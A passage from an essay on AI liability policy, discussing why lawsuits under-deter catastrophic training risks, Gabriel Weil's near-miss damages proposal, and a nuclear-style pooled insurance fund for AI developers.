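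Without insurance, a company can lose no more than it owns, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit when the potential damage is greatest. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, its owners' expected loss is at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm, even if the courts still function after the disaster and work perfectly.

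As a partial remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting juries award extra damages after a small accident to reflect the disaster it could have been. The Hugging Face attack would suit this approach, but a jury would have to quantify a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Christiano and LeCun would give very different estimates.

The liability system for nuclear power is another possible model for AI. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any costs above that. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' test environments, but it could not compensate anyone after an accident that left no survivors.
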